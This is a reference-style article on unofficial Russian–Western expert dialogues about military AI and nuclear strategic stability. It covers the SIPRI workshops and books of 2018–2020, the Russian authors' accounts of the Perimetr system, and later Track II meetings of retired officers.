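# Unofficial dialogues with Russian experts on military AI and strategic stability

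## How unofficial expert dialogue works and which Russian institutes take part

Unofficial dialogues on military AI and strategic stability are meetings where researchers, former diplomats and retired officers from Russia and other countries discuss how artificial intelligence could affect nuclear weapons and the risk of nuclear war. Military AI means machine learning, autonomy and related computing methods used in weapons, intelligence, planning or command. Institutes outside government have organised these meetings since the late 2010s. The best documented are the workshops that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held between 2018 and 2020. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so the value of the meetings depends on what participants learn and whether officials listen to them.

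### Official, Track 1.5 and Track II meetings

In official talks, known as Track I, diplomats and other representatives speak for their governments. Track I negotiations produced New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. A Track II dialogue brings together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who take part in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that runs Track 1.5 and Track II meetings, gives the example of a US–Chinese series on nuclear weapons that brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and serving military officers from 2004 to 2019.

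The US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" for unofficial dialogue in the early 1980s, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), though the practice is much older and had gone by other names. A contributor to Canadian Government Executive thinks it was a mistake to call it "diplomacy", since the participants do not represent a state and should not try to. Some governments have worried that these private meetings intrude on official policy-making. Unofficial talks can also become official (Track One), as those behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did.

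Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute. Under the rule, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works, or who else was there. Organisers can apply the rule to a whole meeting or to one session, or go off the record if they want stricter confidentiality. The rule lets Russians and Americans speak with less risk to their careers. The drawback is that outsiders may learn that a participant doubted his own country's early-warning radars, but not whether he was a retired general or a doctoral student.

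### How a meeting could reach policy

Ideas from unofficial dialogues can reach a ministry in roughly four steps. First, participants learn the reasoning behind the other side's position. A foreign specialist may already know that Moscow objects to American precision weapons, but not which attack on which command post worries a Russian colleague, or why a conventional warhead would not make it less worrying.

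After a meeting, signed papers are the usual way around the non-attribution rule, because an author can choose to publish under his own name what he said in private. The essays in SIPRI's first book on the subject, for example, are mostly expanded versions of talks from a workshop in Stockholm in May 2018, revised after the discussion.

The third step is to brief officials, and the Russian side has a documented precedent for this that predates discussions of AI. In February 2011 a Russian–American council met in Gstaad, Switzerland, to discuss nuclear disarmament and the Middle East. The PIR Center, a Moscow institute, had set up the council with the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation. PIR Center's *Rebuilding the Russian-American Dialogue on Global Security* reports that the council sent its recommendations to both presidents. That December the two organisations met again in Washington,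 where Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department and the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, spoke.

Gottemoeller's career also illustrates the fourth step, in which an expert becomes an official. She ran the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank, until 2008, and then led the American team that negotiated New START. People who make this move bring their contacts and whatever they learned about the other side.

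Any of the steps can fail. The participants may learn nothing, or write a report that no official reads. According to a Princeton University report on US-supported Track II, such work is likely to be less useful where the parties do not think negotiating is in their interest. This condition is relevant to Russia after 2022.

### What "strategic stability" means

Experts at these meetings often agree that strategic stability is good but mean different things by it. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, written for the SIPRI project, used a definition from Pavel Podvig, a physicist who tracks Russia's nuclear forces. Under this definition, strategic stability exists when countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent, meaning their ability to retaliate after an attack. Boulanin added that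 the means of undermining it might be nuclear, conventional, cyber or something else, which makes AI relevant. Podvig (2012) explains the usual reasoning that a country sure it could retaliate has no need to build more weapons and is under no pressure to launch first in a crisis.

Podvig wrote down the definition in order to attack it, arguing that nobody can say how much retaliation is enough. In the early 1980s, US intelligence estimated that after a Soviet surprise attack, each of the three parts of the American force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) could still destroy about 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value, and Washington worried that this might not be enough to deter an attack. According to a Soviet document from the late 1980s, when Moscow had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, a retaliatory strike would destroy about 80 targets in the United States, and the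 people who wrote it seemed content with that. Podvig argues that because the numbers are arbitrary, politics decides what counts as a threat. Russia treated missile defence as gravely destabilising except in 1991, after September 11 and in 2010, when it wanted good relations or a treaty.

Definitions differ even within SIPRI. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) keeps Podvig's wording as a precondition but defines stability itself as the absence of incentives to strike first or to build up nuclear forces. It also records much broader usages, up to a world in which states enjoy "peaceful and harmonious relations". The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the first-strike part of this definition in 1990, according to *Strategic Stability Revisited* (2017) by the Russian scholar Zolotarev. *Strengthening Strategic Stability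 with Russia*, by Chivvis, Radin and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the term for the probability of a strategic nuclear exchange. The choice of definition affects what a dialogue covers. A narrow one includes drones that can find submarines but excludes diplomatic quarrels. Under the broadest, nearly everything Russia and NATO disagree about belongs on the agenda, and AI may never come up.

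Podvig's criticism is good, but it is awkward for anyone studying AI, because governments could likewise exaggerate or ignore AI as suits them. His definition still fits the subject better than the others because it depends on confidence, which is a belief about somebody else's capabilities and can be changed by conversation.

### Where AI touches nuclear risk

Boulanin and colleagues expect machine learning to sift early-warning data from satellites and radar faster, which could give leaders a clearer picture and more time to decide. It could also give them a convincing false alarm. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, could not confirm or rule out an attack, but he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. A better system might not have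 made that mistake, but if it had, an officer who had seen it be right for years might not have overruled it.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems through which a state warns, orders and directs its nuclear forces. AI could strengthen stability here by detecting intruders in the networks or predicting which component will fail, so that leaders trust their orders to get through and feel less need to hurry. The danger is in handing judgement to AI. Perimetr, known in the West as "Dead Hand", shows how far automation went without machine learning. As Boulanin and colleagues describe the system, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985, it checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and whether the link to the General Staff had been lost. If all three conditions held, launch authority passed to the crew in a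 protected bunker. The crew preserved some human control, the principle that people decide on the use of a weapon. If a machine-learning model replaced the crew, even its engineers might be unable to explain what would trigger it, and an adversary would know even less. Boulanin and colleagues found that most nuclear specialists want machine learning kept out of this area.

The third link, the tracking of hidden forces, bears directly on Podvig's definition. Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter because an enemy cannot find them all. Cheap autonomous vessels could wait in the narrow waters that submarines must pass through, and AI-assisted reconnaissance could find mobile launchers on land. Naval experts view the idea of a transparent ocean with "extreme scepticism", since seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. SIPRI (2025) likewise judged that large and varied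 arsenals would probably stay survivable in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea might not. The same technology can also aid stability through verification, because software that finds launchers in satellite images can help check that a treaty partner has no more of them than it promised.

Military AI is no longer a hypothetical subject for Russian experts, and some of it has developed faster than the SIPRI team expected. In 2020 the team thought the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. By 2025 SIPRI could cite Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones on Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. It could also cite Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, which lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use.

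A state that believes a rival's AI will soon expose its submarines may put its forces on higher alert or automate its launch procedures, even if the AI capability does not exist. Inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles. The best argument for bringing experts together is that they might be able to correct wrong beliefs about a rival's software.

### The PIR Center, IMEMO and RIAC

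Vladimir Orlov founded the PIR Center in 1994 as a private think tank, according to World Economic Forum's *Vladimir Orlov*; he later also headed a centre at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The PIR Center is legally an autonomous non-profit organisation. It specialises in nuclear non-proliferation and lists "defending Russia's national interests at the international level" among its purposes. It has at times received money from abroad. The Justice Ministry put it on its list of "foreign agents" in September 2014 because of this funding and what the ministry called political activity, The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to ‘Foreign Agents’ List* (2014) reported. By 2020 the centre was on a register of socially oriented non-profits that the Economic Development Ministry compiled on President Putin's behalf. It now describes its work as second-track diplomacy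 "based on the position and priorities of the Russian Foreign Ministry". The cover of PIR Center's *Информационный бюллетень* (2026) shows its October 2025 meeting with Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov at the ministry.

IMEMO, the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, is the oldest of the three and the most plainly a state body. Founded in 1956, it belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and is legally a federal budgetary institution, so the state owns it and pays for its basic work. It is named after Yevgeny Primakov, who directed it in the 1980s and later became foreign minister and prime minister. One member of its directorate, Vladimir Baranovsky, also belongs to RIAC, according to RIAC's *Individual Members*, and sat on SIPRI's governing board when the AI books came out.

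A presidential decree of 2 February 2010 established the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC). RIAC's *General Information* describes it as a non-profit academic and diplomatic think tank and a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society, but does not identify its funders. Its founders were the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Academy of Sciences, the main industrialists' union and the Interfax news agency, according to Interkomitet's *Russian Council on Foreign Affairs*. On RIAC's tenth anniversary, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov congratulated it as chairman of its Board of Trustees.

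A meeting with these institutes can therefore be Track II by its participant list but closer to Track 1.5 in substance. The dispute over how independent the institutes remain sharpened after 2022. A Russian expert who works from the ministry's priorities will have readers in Moscow, but his foreign colleagues may hear only the official line in a more relaxed setting. An expert with no contacts in the ministry can speak freely, but nobody in Moscow will read the report.

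### What counts as a result

Five kinds of result can count in a dialogue's favour. They run from the easiest to check to the hardest:

- **Publications.** Anyone can read them. They show what a participant was willing to sign, which may be less than he said.
- **Shared vocabulary.** Experts on both sides start to use a term such as "human control" in the same sense, and go on doing so when they write separately.
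- **Contacts.** Former participants write together, invite each other back, or answer a message in a bad week. Most of this leaves no public trace.
- **Proposals.** The group produces something specific enough for an official to accept or refuse, for example a confidence-building measure: a notification or exchange of information that makes a state's intentions easier to read.
- **Changes in policy.** A government adopts a position, signs a text or alters a deployment, and would not have done so without the dialogue.

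It is hard to show that these dialogues influence governments. Officials also hear from their own staff, their intelligence services and their allies, and seldom say who changed their minds. The non-attribution rule hides who first made a suggestion, and organisers have a reason to claim influence because they have donors to satisfy. NTI credits its Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities with ideas that governments adopted at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, but it dates the start of that dialogue to 2014, by which time two of the four summits had taken place. The claim may well be true of the later two. Better evidence would be an official's statement of where an idea came from, or a distinctive phrase that appears in an expert paper and later in a government document, though the phrase could have reached both from another source.

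## The SIPRI workshops and books on AI and nuclear risk, 2018–2020

A two-year grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded SIPRI's project on AI and nuclear weapons. Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman and Petr Topychkanov, a Russian specialist then on SIPRI's staff, led the work. They held four main workshops and published three books of essays and a final report. Four Russians wrote chapters, which show what they were willing to say publicly about military AI and, in three cases, about Russia's forces.

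### From workshop to book

| Workshop | Co-host | Experts | Publication and Russian authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 22–23 May 2018 | none | over 35 | Volume I, May 2019: Topychkanov |
| Beijing, 6–7 September 2018 | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | over 35 | Volume II, October 2019: Vasily Kashin, Vadim Kozyulin |
| Colombo, 25–26 February 2019 | Pathfinder Foundation | over 30 | Volume III, April 2020: Dmitry Stefanovich |
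| New York, 8–9 May 2019 | EastWest Institute | over 25 | Final report, June 2020, which drew on all four workshops |

The first three meetings covered Europe and North America, East Asia, and South Asia in turn. In Beijing, small groups also worked through hypothetical crises to see how military AI might make them worse and what might calm them. The New York meeting compared the regions, and SIPRI (2019) reported that it ended with a long session on confidence-building measures. Russians took part throughout, and EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* lists Russia among the eleven countries represented in New York.

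The meetings were at least partly Track 1.5. SIPRI's guests in Stockholm included government representatives, and Michiru Nishida, who wrote for the Beijing volume, headed the disarmament unit of Japan's Foreign Ministry. The two Russians in that volume, Kashin and Kozyulin, were not serving officials. Kashin worked at the Higher School of Economics and the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Kozyulin, who had earlier worked for the Foreign Ministry, ran projects at the PIR Center.

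Turning the talks into essays took about a year or more, and SIPRI's researchers commented on the drafts. Participants who did not write an essay are identified only by nationality, if at all. The closing chapter of Saalman's volume, for example, records that Russian and American participants in Beijing both feared that people would trust automated systems too much and act rashly. Both also thought faster machines could give people more time to check the data in a crisis. RIAC reported a consensus at the same meeting that nuclear powers would soon use the new technologies to modernise their strategic weapons.

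Stefanovich's chapter is easy to misdate to 2019, the year of the Colombo workshop, because the book came out long after the talk. Boulanin and colleagues made the same mistake in a footnote that dates volume III to April 2019. It came out in April 2020 and cites volume II, which is from October 2019. The book is about South Asia, but it has a chapter on Russia because its editor, Topychkanov, included countries that matter to the region as threats or as sources of technology and ideas.

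### Two Russian accounts of Perimetr

Perimetr is the best example of what these books offer a foreign reader, because Stefanovich and Topychkanov cite the same Russian general on it and reach different conclusions. Stefanovich covers it in one paragraph of his chapter.

*Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces*, Topychkanov's chapter in the volume Boulanin edited, argues that Moscow automated a great deal without ever replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Soviet missile defence and early warning depended on computers from the start, since people could not process the data fast enough. By some estimates, Soviet research on the two up to the early 1970s cost more than the country's missile and space programmes combined. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 then limited missile defences, and Moscow could spend more on weapons and command systems that would survive a first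 strike. It decided to develop Perimetr in 1974.

As Topychkanov describes it, a person can put Perimetr on alert, or the system can go on alert by itself when its sensors detect a nuclear attack. It then requests a yes or no from the General Staff, which passes the question to the president if it can reach him. If no reply comes, the request goes to the "nuclear briefcase", and after that to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Perimetr starts the retaliation only if none of them replies. Authorised commanders can see every change of status and cancel it.

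On this account, Perimetr launches unless a person stops it, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve the launch. The project's final report gives a more reassuring version, with a crew in a bunker. Yet a table of Russian systems in the same report, which Topychkanov wrote with Boulanin and other colleagues, lists Perimetr as deployed for "automated launch of a nuclear strike based on data from sensors". Since a single research team describes the system in three ways, a reader with only open sources cannot expect to settle whether Perimetr needs a living person to launch.

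Stefanovich starts from a similar position in his chapter, *Artificial intelligence advances in Russian strategic weapons*, writing that humans remain in the decision-making loop "at all times" and that autonomous execution of orders by Perimetr is only a theoretical possibility. He suggests treating the system as one more part of Russia's nuclear command and control, with rockets that carry the signal. But he adds that a fully automated launch process is technically feasible and that parts of it may already exist. He also writes that Russia might again consider delegating launch authority to Perimetr in advance if strategic stability deteriorated fast, for example because the United States deployed intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Europe.

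The 1987 INF Treaty had banned those missiles, but the United States withdrew from it in August 2019, between the Colombo workshop and the chapter's publication. The ban had therefore ended by the time foreign readers saw the warning.

Both authors cite a November 2018 interview with Viktor Esin, a retired colonel general and former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. According to Topychkanov, Esin confirmed that Perimetr was working and had been upgraded, but said it would not be effective if American missiles returned to Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union had 39,197 warheads when Perimetr entered service in 1985, while Russia had an estimated 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were deployed. Topychkanov concluded that Moscow might move towards pre-emptive, limited nuclear strikes, and that a system for mass retaliation would then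 matter less.

Stefanovich therefore thinks the American deployment makes Perimetr more important, while Topychkanov thinks it makes the system less so. Esin's argument was about pre-emption, and Stefanovich seems to have added the step to delegated authority himself. The two predictions are compatible, though, because a frightened government could plan to strike first and also delegate retaliation in case its first strike came too late.

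A foreign reader learns more here about Russian reasoning than about Russian hardware. Stefanovich warns that Russia might respond to missiles in Europe by loosening human control over its own launches, which would endanger the United States even if nobody intended a war. An American official who favours the missiles may have expected Russia to build more of its own, but not considered this risk. However, a Russian who simply wanted to keep the missiles out of Europe would have every reason to give the same warning.

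Open sources cannot confirm much of the rest. Topychkanov describes two views of what Perimetr has ever been able to do. A 2001 book on Russian nuclear forces, edited by Pavel Podvig, says that the full system was never activated and that only the command rockets operated. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, described a fully operational system in 2009 and said that upgrades were continuing. Russia froze Perimetr in 1995, and the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was working again, but officials have never explained why they revived it. Stefanovich's remark that delegation might "once more" be possible implies that it had been an option before, but he gives no date or document. Podvig (2019) discussed the wider subject at the New York workshop in a talk called *Nuclear command and control and AI*.

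### How machines could shape a human decision

Stefanovich gave the Russian authors' most useful warning, which applies whatever Perimetr can do. He said the Strategic Rocket Forces already used elements of AI to support people's decisions in the field, and he feared that in wartime the machine's conclusions would shape what operators and commanders thought. A person would still assess the situation and give the order, but would rely on data "provided exclusively by the machines".

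This weakens the assurance, which Stefanovich also gave, that humans remain in the loop. In the false alarm of 1983, Petrov could at least see how few missiles the system showed. An officer whose software has already combined the sensor data, judged the attacker's intentions and ranked the possible responses has less raw data that might give him reason to doubt the warning. Stefanovich expected AI to do this kind of work in early warning and command, where it would assess the scale and origin of an attack, forecast the damage and help prepare the retaliation.

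Kozyulin raised a similar worry from a different starting point. His chapter in volume II, *Regulatory frameworks for military artificial intelligence*, deals with three dangers. Weapons might choose targets without meaningful human control. AI might improve missile defence, cyberattack and hypersonic weapons until a disarming first strike looked possible. Armed forces might hand over so much data collection, analysis and operational work to machines that people no longer had time to think, a danger Kozyulin called "strategic time pressure".

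Kozyulin describes human control shrinking in stages. At first the user tells the software what to do at every point on a route. Later the software works out how to get from one point to the next, and in the end it receives only an objective, such as securing an area. Kozyulin compares the result to stock trading, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. A future commander might only choose among scenarios compiled by AI and press the start button. The comparison shows how control can shrink without anybody deciding to give it up, but it probably overstates how quickly this would happen, because a general can't recall a missile, whereas a bank can survive many bad trades.

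### Limited money, a disappointing robot and China

In *Artificial intelligence and military advances in Russia*, Kashin, a specialist on China's defence industry, calculated that the Russian economy in 2018 was 15.7 percent of the size of China's and 19.4 percent of the size of America's, after adjusting for differences in prices. Russian military spending was also slowly falling as a share of the economy. He argued that Russia therefore had to concentrate on a few fields where it might achieve a breakthrough, with AI high among them, and neglect others. When he wrote, Russia still had no comprehensive national programme for AI.

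The government presented a draft AI strategy in October 2019, the month Kashin's chapter appeared. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the draft did not mention military uses. They also found problems that more money would not fix, among them corruption and heavy state control of innovation. Herman Gref, the head of the state-linked bank Sberbank, put the number of AI researchers in Russia at 6,000 to 6,500 in 2017. Amazon had more than 10,000 employees working on its Alexa voice assistant alone.

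Kashin's best evidence is the Uran-9, an unmanned light tank with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia was one of the few countries to have used remotely controlled ground robots in combat, and the Uran-9 did poorly. Its operators could not see enough of its surroundings, which made it hard to use alongside other units. Russia adopted it for mass production anyway, but Kashin expected it to do only specialised jobs, such as armed reconnaissance of fortifications. He also reported that Russia wanted to make such vehicles more autonomous. That is a reasonable engineering response to the operators' limited view, and it shows how the failure of remote control can become an argument for removing the human operator.

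Some of the research Stefanovich found was just as modest. One group had modelled an automated supply system for units with mobile missiles. Another had built a neural network to predict how much longer the rocket forces' equipment would last, and had tested it at full scale on non-military equipment. Software of this kind is not especially frightening, and it could be valuable to a force with many old missiles and radios.

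Kashin, Stefanovich and Topychkanov disagree about the purpose of Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that President Putin presented in 2018. Kashin thought it was partly for delivering nuclear weapons. Stefanovich thought that, contrary to popular belief, it might be used for surveillance or laying mines. Topychkanov thought its mission depended on its payload, and he saw control as the harder problem. In theory, a person supervises Poseidon from start to finish through a trailing antenna, but it was unclear to him how Russia could maintain that link in combat without revealing the drone's position. All three were writing before Poseidon entered service, and their disagreement suggests that they too were relying on press reports and official hints.

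Kashin expected Russia to turn to China for help with AI because it had lost many of its channels to Western partners. He cited discussions about the Chinese company Huawei buying a leading Russian developer of facial recognition. But he also described China as the main competitor of Russia's arms exporters, and he did not say how much of its knowledge China would share with a competitor, although the two governments held talks on military AI in 2024.

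### Kozyulin's proposals for control

Of the four, Kozyulin said the most about what governments should do. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons was a distant prospect and a political declaration would be the easiest first step. He suggested that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons could serve as a guide.

Kozyulin's most specific idea was to build on two existing European agreements. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, states exchange data on their major weapons, announce certain exercises and let foreigners visit airbases. He proposed adding armed drones to the list that covers combat aircraft and helicopters. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped five categories of weapon, and he wanted a future version to also cover hypersonic missiles, armed drones and autonomous ground vehicles. He thought East Asia could one day copy both.

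An advantage of this plan is that inspectors would not need to examine software to tell remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones, because Kozyulin would count them together. But the plan does not address the danger he describes best, since a government could declare every drone it owned and still let an algorithm rush its generals into decisions. He also admitted that the political climate was unfavourable. His chapter discusses many American programmes and some British and Chinese ones, but no Russian weapons. Kashin, Stefanovich and Topychkanov were much more forthcoming about these.

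Stefanovich wrote that other countries have to estimate Russia's nuclear capabilities, and that their estimates can be wrong. He wanted governments to make nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including the role of machine learning, a permanent subject of their talks.

### The final report and its readers

SIPRI had planned the final report for autumn 2019 but published it in June 2020. Boulanin and colleagues recommended that governments and experts first agree on a common vocabulary and a realistic picture of the risks. States should then be more open about military AI, for instance by publishing their doctrines and saying what limits they place on AI in nuclear forces. In the press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin complained that nuclear-armed states had not been transparent about this. The team also wanted rivals to work together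 on problems that hurt them all, such as unreliable AI.

Boulanin and colleagues' last recommendation was for concrete limits. The boldest was an agreement not to build a fully automated nuclear command system. Verifying it would mean reading the code, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. They accepted that such an agreement might have to do without verification, as the 1972 ban on biological weapons does. They also proposed safeguards that a state could adopt on its own: testing new systems thoroughly, using several types of sensor with different recognition software, and having trained people check every warning.

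The Russian government took a different position. In a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018, Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how much human control was enough, and it wanted each state to set its own standards. It considered the person who programmed the system or ordered its use responsible. These views would be compatible with a ban on fully automated launch, but they would let Moscow decide what counted as fully automated.

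There is some evidence that the project reached officials. Some attended the workshops, and the Swedish embassy in Seoul helped SIPRI launch the second volume there in February 2020, with Kozyulin on the panel. This does not show that any government adopted a recommendation. The influence of the most prominent one, on human control, would be hard to trace because a government that later endorsed it could have got the idea elsewhere. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative noted in Boulanin's volume that American officials already ruled out using nuclear weapons without human authorisation, citing a statement from April 2018, a month before the first workshop.

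Saalman (2020), drawing on the Beijing volume, thought it might be too early for an official agreement on AI and nuclear risk. She recommended reviving dormant Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues and adding AI to their agendas, to lay the groundwork for talks between China, Russia and the United States.

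## Other dialogues before the full-scale invasion, 2017–February 2022

Russian and American experts also met outside the SIPRI project, usually to discuss arms control, and AI was seldom more than one of many topics. On 9 November 2017 the Carnegie Moscow Center hosted a forum on "full scope" strategic stability, part of an annual conference between the Russian Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Sciences. Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American academy's arms control committee, spoke alongside Steven Fetter of the University of Maryland and Sergey Oznobishchev of IMEMO. One of the moderators was Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general who had run a Defence Ministry research institute. According to Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-Russia Dialogue on Full Scope Strategic Stability* (2017), the speakers' theme was the effect of "technological challenges" on strategic stability.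 The published notice does not mention AI, and the speakers could as easily have meant hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks.

The PIR Center and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, ran a working group in 2017 and 2018 that left a fuller record. Margoev (2019) summarised the results in *Pursuing Enhanced Strategic Stability Through Russia-U.S. Dialogue*, with a chapter on cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which he thought could escalate to nuclear war. His list of subjects for the two governments includes missile defence, hypersonic gliders and confidence-building measures in space, but not AI. He also criticised the definition of strategic stability that Russia and China adopted in 2016. It included non-interference in other states' politics, and he wrote that stability in so broad a sense would be almost unachievable.

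### Kozyulin and the PIR Center

Vadim Kozyulin did most of the PIR Center's work on military AI. He was the only Russian on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, according to the PIR Center's *PIR-25*. His fullest statement in English is a paper for a workshop at UN headquarters in New York in August 2019. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised the workshop with two American institutes, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, and Switzerland paid for it. The organisers commissioned papers from an American, a Chinese and a Russian contributor, which appear in the office's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

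Kozyulin mainly argued that armed forces might hand over decisions to AI without choosing to. Since 2014 Russia has had a National Defence Operations Centre in Moscow, whose software automatically monitors open sources, forecasts world events and drafts recommendations. As data accumulate and crises move faster, it becomes tempting to let the software choose the response as well. Kozyulin thought this might happen as a "purely technical unwitting" step that no general or politician had approved.

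He added that the Russian military was still reluctant. Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, considered it almost impossible to write algorithms for every combat scenario and would use AI only to prepare information for the commander. That is only partly reassuring, because Stefanovich worried in his SIPRI chapter about a commander who gets all his information from a machine.

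Kozyulin also feared that states unable to match a rival's technology would look for other, often more destructive, ways to threaten it. He gave two Russian examples, the Poseidon underwater drone and a nuclear missile placed on the ocean floor. Jennifer Spindel, an American political scientist who introduced the papers, added that a state might put its nuclear forces on higher alert and delegate launch authority in advance if it thought AI had exposed them.

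In the paper, Kozyulin wrote that Russia's defence industry treated autonomy as a gap to close, that rivalry gave the military a reason to postpone moral questions, and that Russian civil society gave the issue little attention. But he also argued that Russia could not afford to economise on military AI, because saving money now might lead to a catastrophic strategic loss later. He wanted both international rules and more Russian spending, a common position in arms control but one that does not reassure rivals.

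His proposal expanded the one he made in the SIPRI volume. He regarded military AI as an improvement to known weapons, so he thought the usual transparency measures could apply. States would publish data on new unmanned air, land, sea and underwater systems, as the Vienna Document requires for some conventional weapons. Taken literally, this would require Russia to publish data on Poseidon. States would also share information on demonstrations of new autonomous weapons and give notice of certain military activities.

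Spindel reported that all three contributors thought it unwise to let AI make launch decisions but saw promise in using it for nuclear early warning. Kozyulin's own text hardly supports the second point, since he warned that letting AI assess threats would make an unintended war more likely. The Chinese contributors thought that the major powers were unlikely to agree on controlling algorithms, given the state of their relations. At the end of the workshop, participants generally agreed that the UN was a useful place to continue the discussion.

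Kozyulin also spoke in Moscow alongside Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School, at a seminar that the PIR Center held with the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, according to the PIR Center. Kozyulin predicted that neural networks would probably never be able to explain their decisions to people. Lewis, whose programme studied "war algorithms" from 2018 to 2020, proposed sixteen points for lawyers to consider when reviewing weapons that use AI. People from the Foreign Ministry, the Red Cross and RIAC attended.

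The most direct US–Russian exchange on AI and strategic stability was a seminar on reducing nuclear risks, held in Moscow on 10–11 December 2019 by the PIR Center and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. PIR Center (2019) listed AI's impact on strategic stability among the issues discussed. The meeting was Track 1.5 because a serving arms control official from the Russian Foreign Ministry contributed. Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov sent written theses.

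The PIR Center later published two of the American papers in *Strategic (In)security* (Zwack and Kosal 2020), with Kozyulin as peer reviewer. Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech called AI's effects on strategic stability speculative. She expected AI to help with sorting sensor data, supporting commanders and defending networks, and she thought the obstacles to controlling it were mainly political. Peter Zwack, a retired brigadier general and former US defence attaché in Moscow, asked whether countries that distrust each other could have credible arms control for AI. He recommended more contact between the two militaries, including between the American command responsible for nuclear forces and Russia's rocket forces. Vladimir Orlov, the PIR Center's founder, wrote that a Russian expert could endorse most of Zwack's points.

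### The retired officers' dialogue

The EastWest Institute, which had co-hosted SIPRI's New York workshop, started a Track II dialogue of retired American and Russian officers in 2020. According to the institute's *EWI Convenes First Meeting of Track 2 U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue*, they first met online on 5 October and discussed emerging technologies and arms control. The institute closed at the end of that year, and the Stimson Center took over the project and its staff in 2021. The group held four online sessions in all. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the dialogue, as it had SIPRI's project and the PIR Center's working group with Monterey.

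The participants were very senior retired officers. The Americans included John Abizaid, a former head of US Central Command; George Casey, a former Army chief of staff; Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe; and Karl Eikenberry, a lieutenant general who became ambassador to Afghanistan. The Russians were Dvorkin; Pavel Zolotarev; Viktor Esin, whose interview on Perimetr both SIPRI authors had cited; and Evgeny Buzhinsky, a vice-president of RIAC who had run the Defence Ministry's treaties department. The supporting experts included Kozyulin, by then at the Diplomatic Academy, and SIPRI's Lora Saalman.

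*U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues, 2022) presents the findings. Nataliya Stepanova of Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies wrote the overview, drawing on outside experts as well as the sessions. She took sole responsibility for the framing, so readers cannot safely attribute any of the overview's advice to a particular general.

The overview advises against using AI to manage critical infrastructure, especially nuclear command and control, because AI is unpredictable. It calls weapons that choose their own targets and fight without human intervention "utterly undesirable". Stepanova described AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China, with private companies far ahead of governments. But her bulleted recommendations on emerging technologies don't mention AI, so they omit the advice on nuclear command. The recommendations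 are joint planning on new technologies in general, a common definition of hypersonic weapons, and steps against the spread of missile technology.

In the discussion of cybersecurity, the Russian side said that Perimetr was not exposed to cyber threats, presumably as reassurance. An American who had read Topychkanov's account, in which Perimetr launches unless somebody stops it, might still have worried about that default. Stepanova recorded no American reply.

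Vladimir Ivanov, who directed the project, wrote that the participants were "roughly on the same page" on most issues, except NATO's expansion, the regulation of new military technologies, and how to bring China into arms control. The disagreement over new technologies reflected their governments' positions on the next treaty. Washington wanted it to cover every nuclear warhead, while Moscow wanted it to cover every weapon, nuclear or not, that could affect strategic stability.

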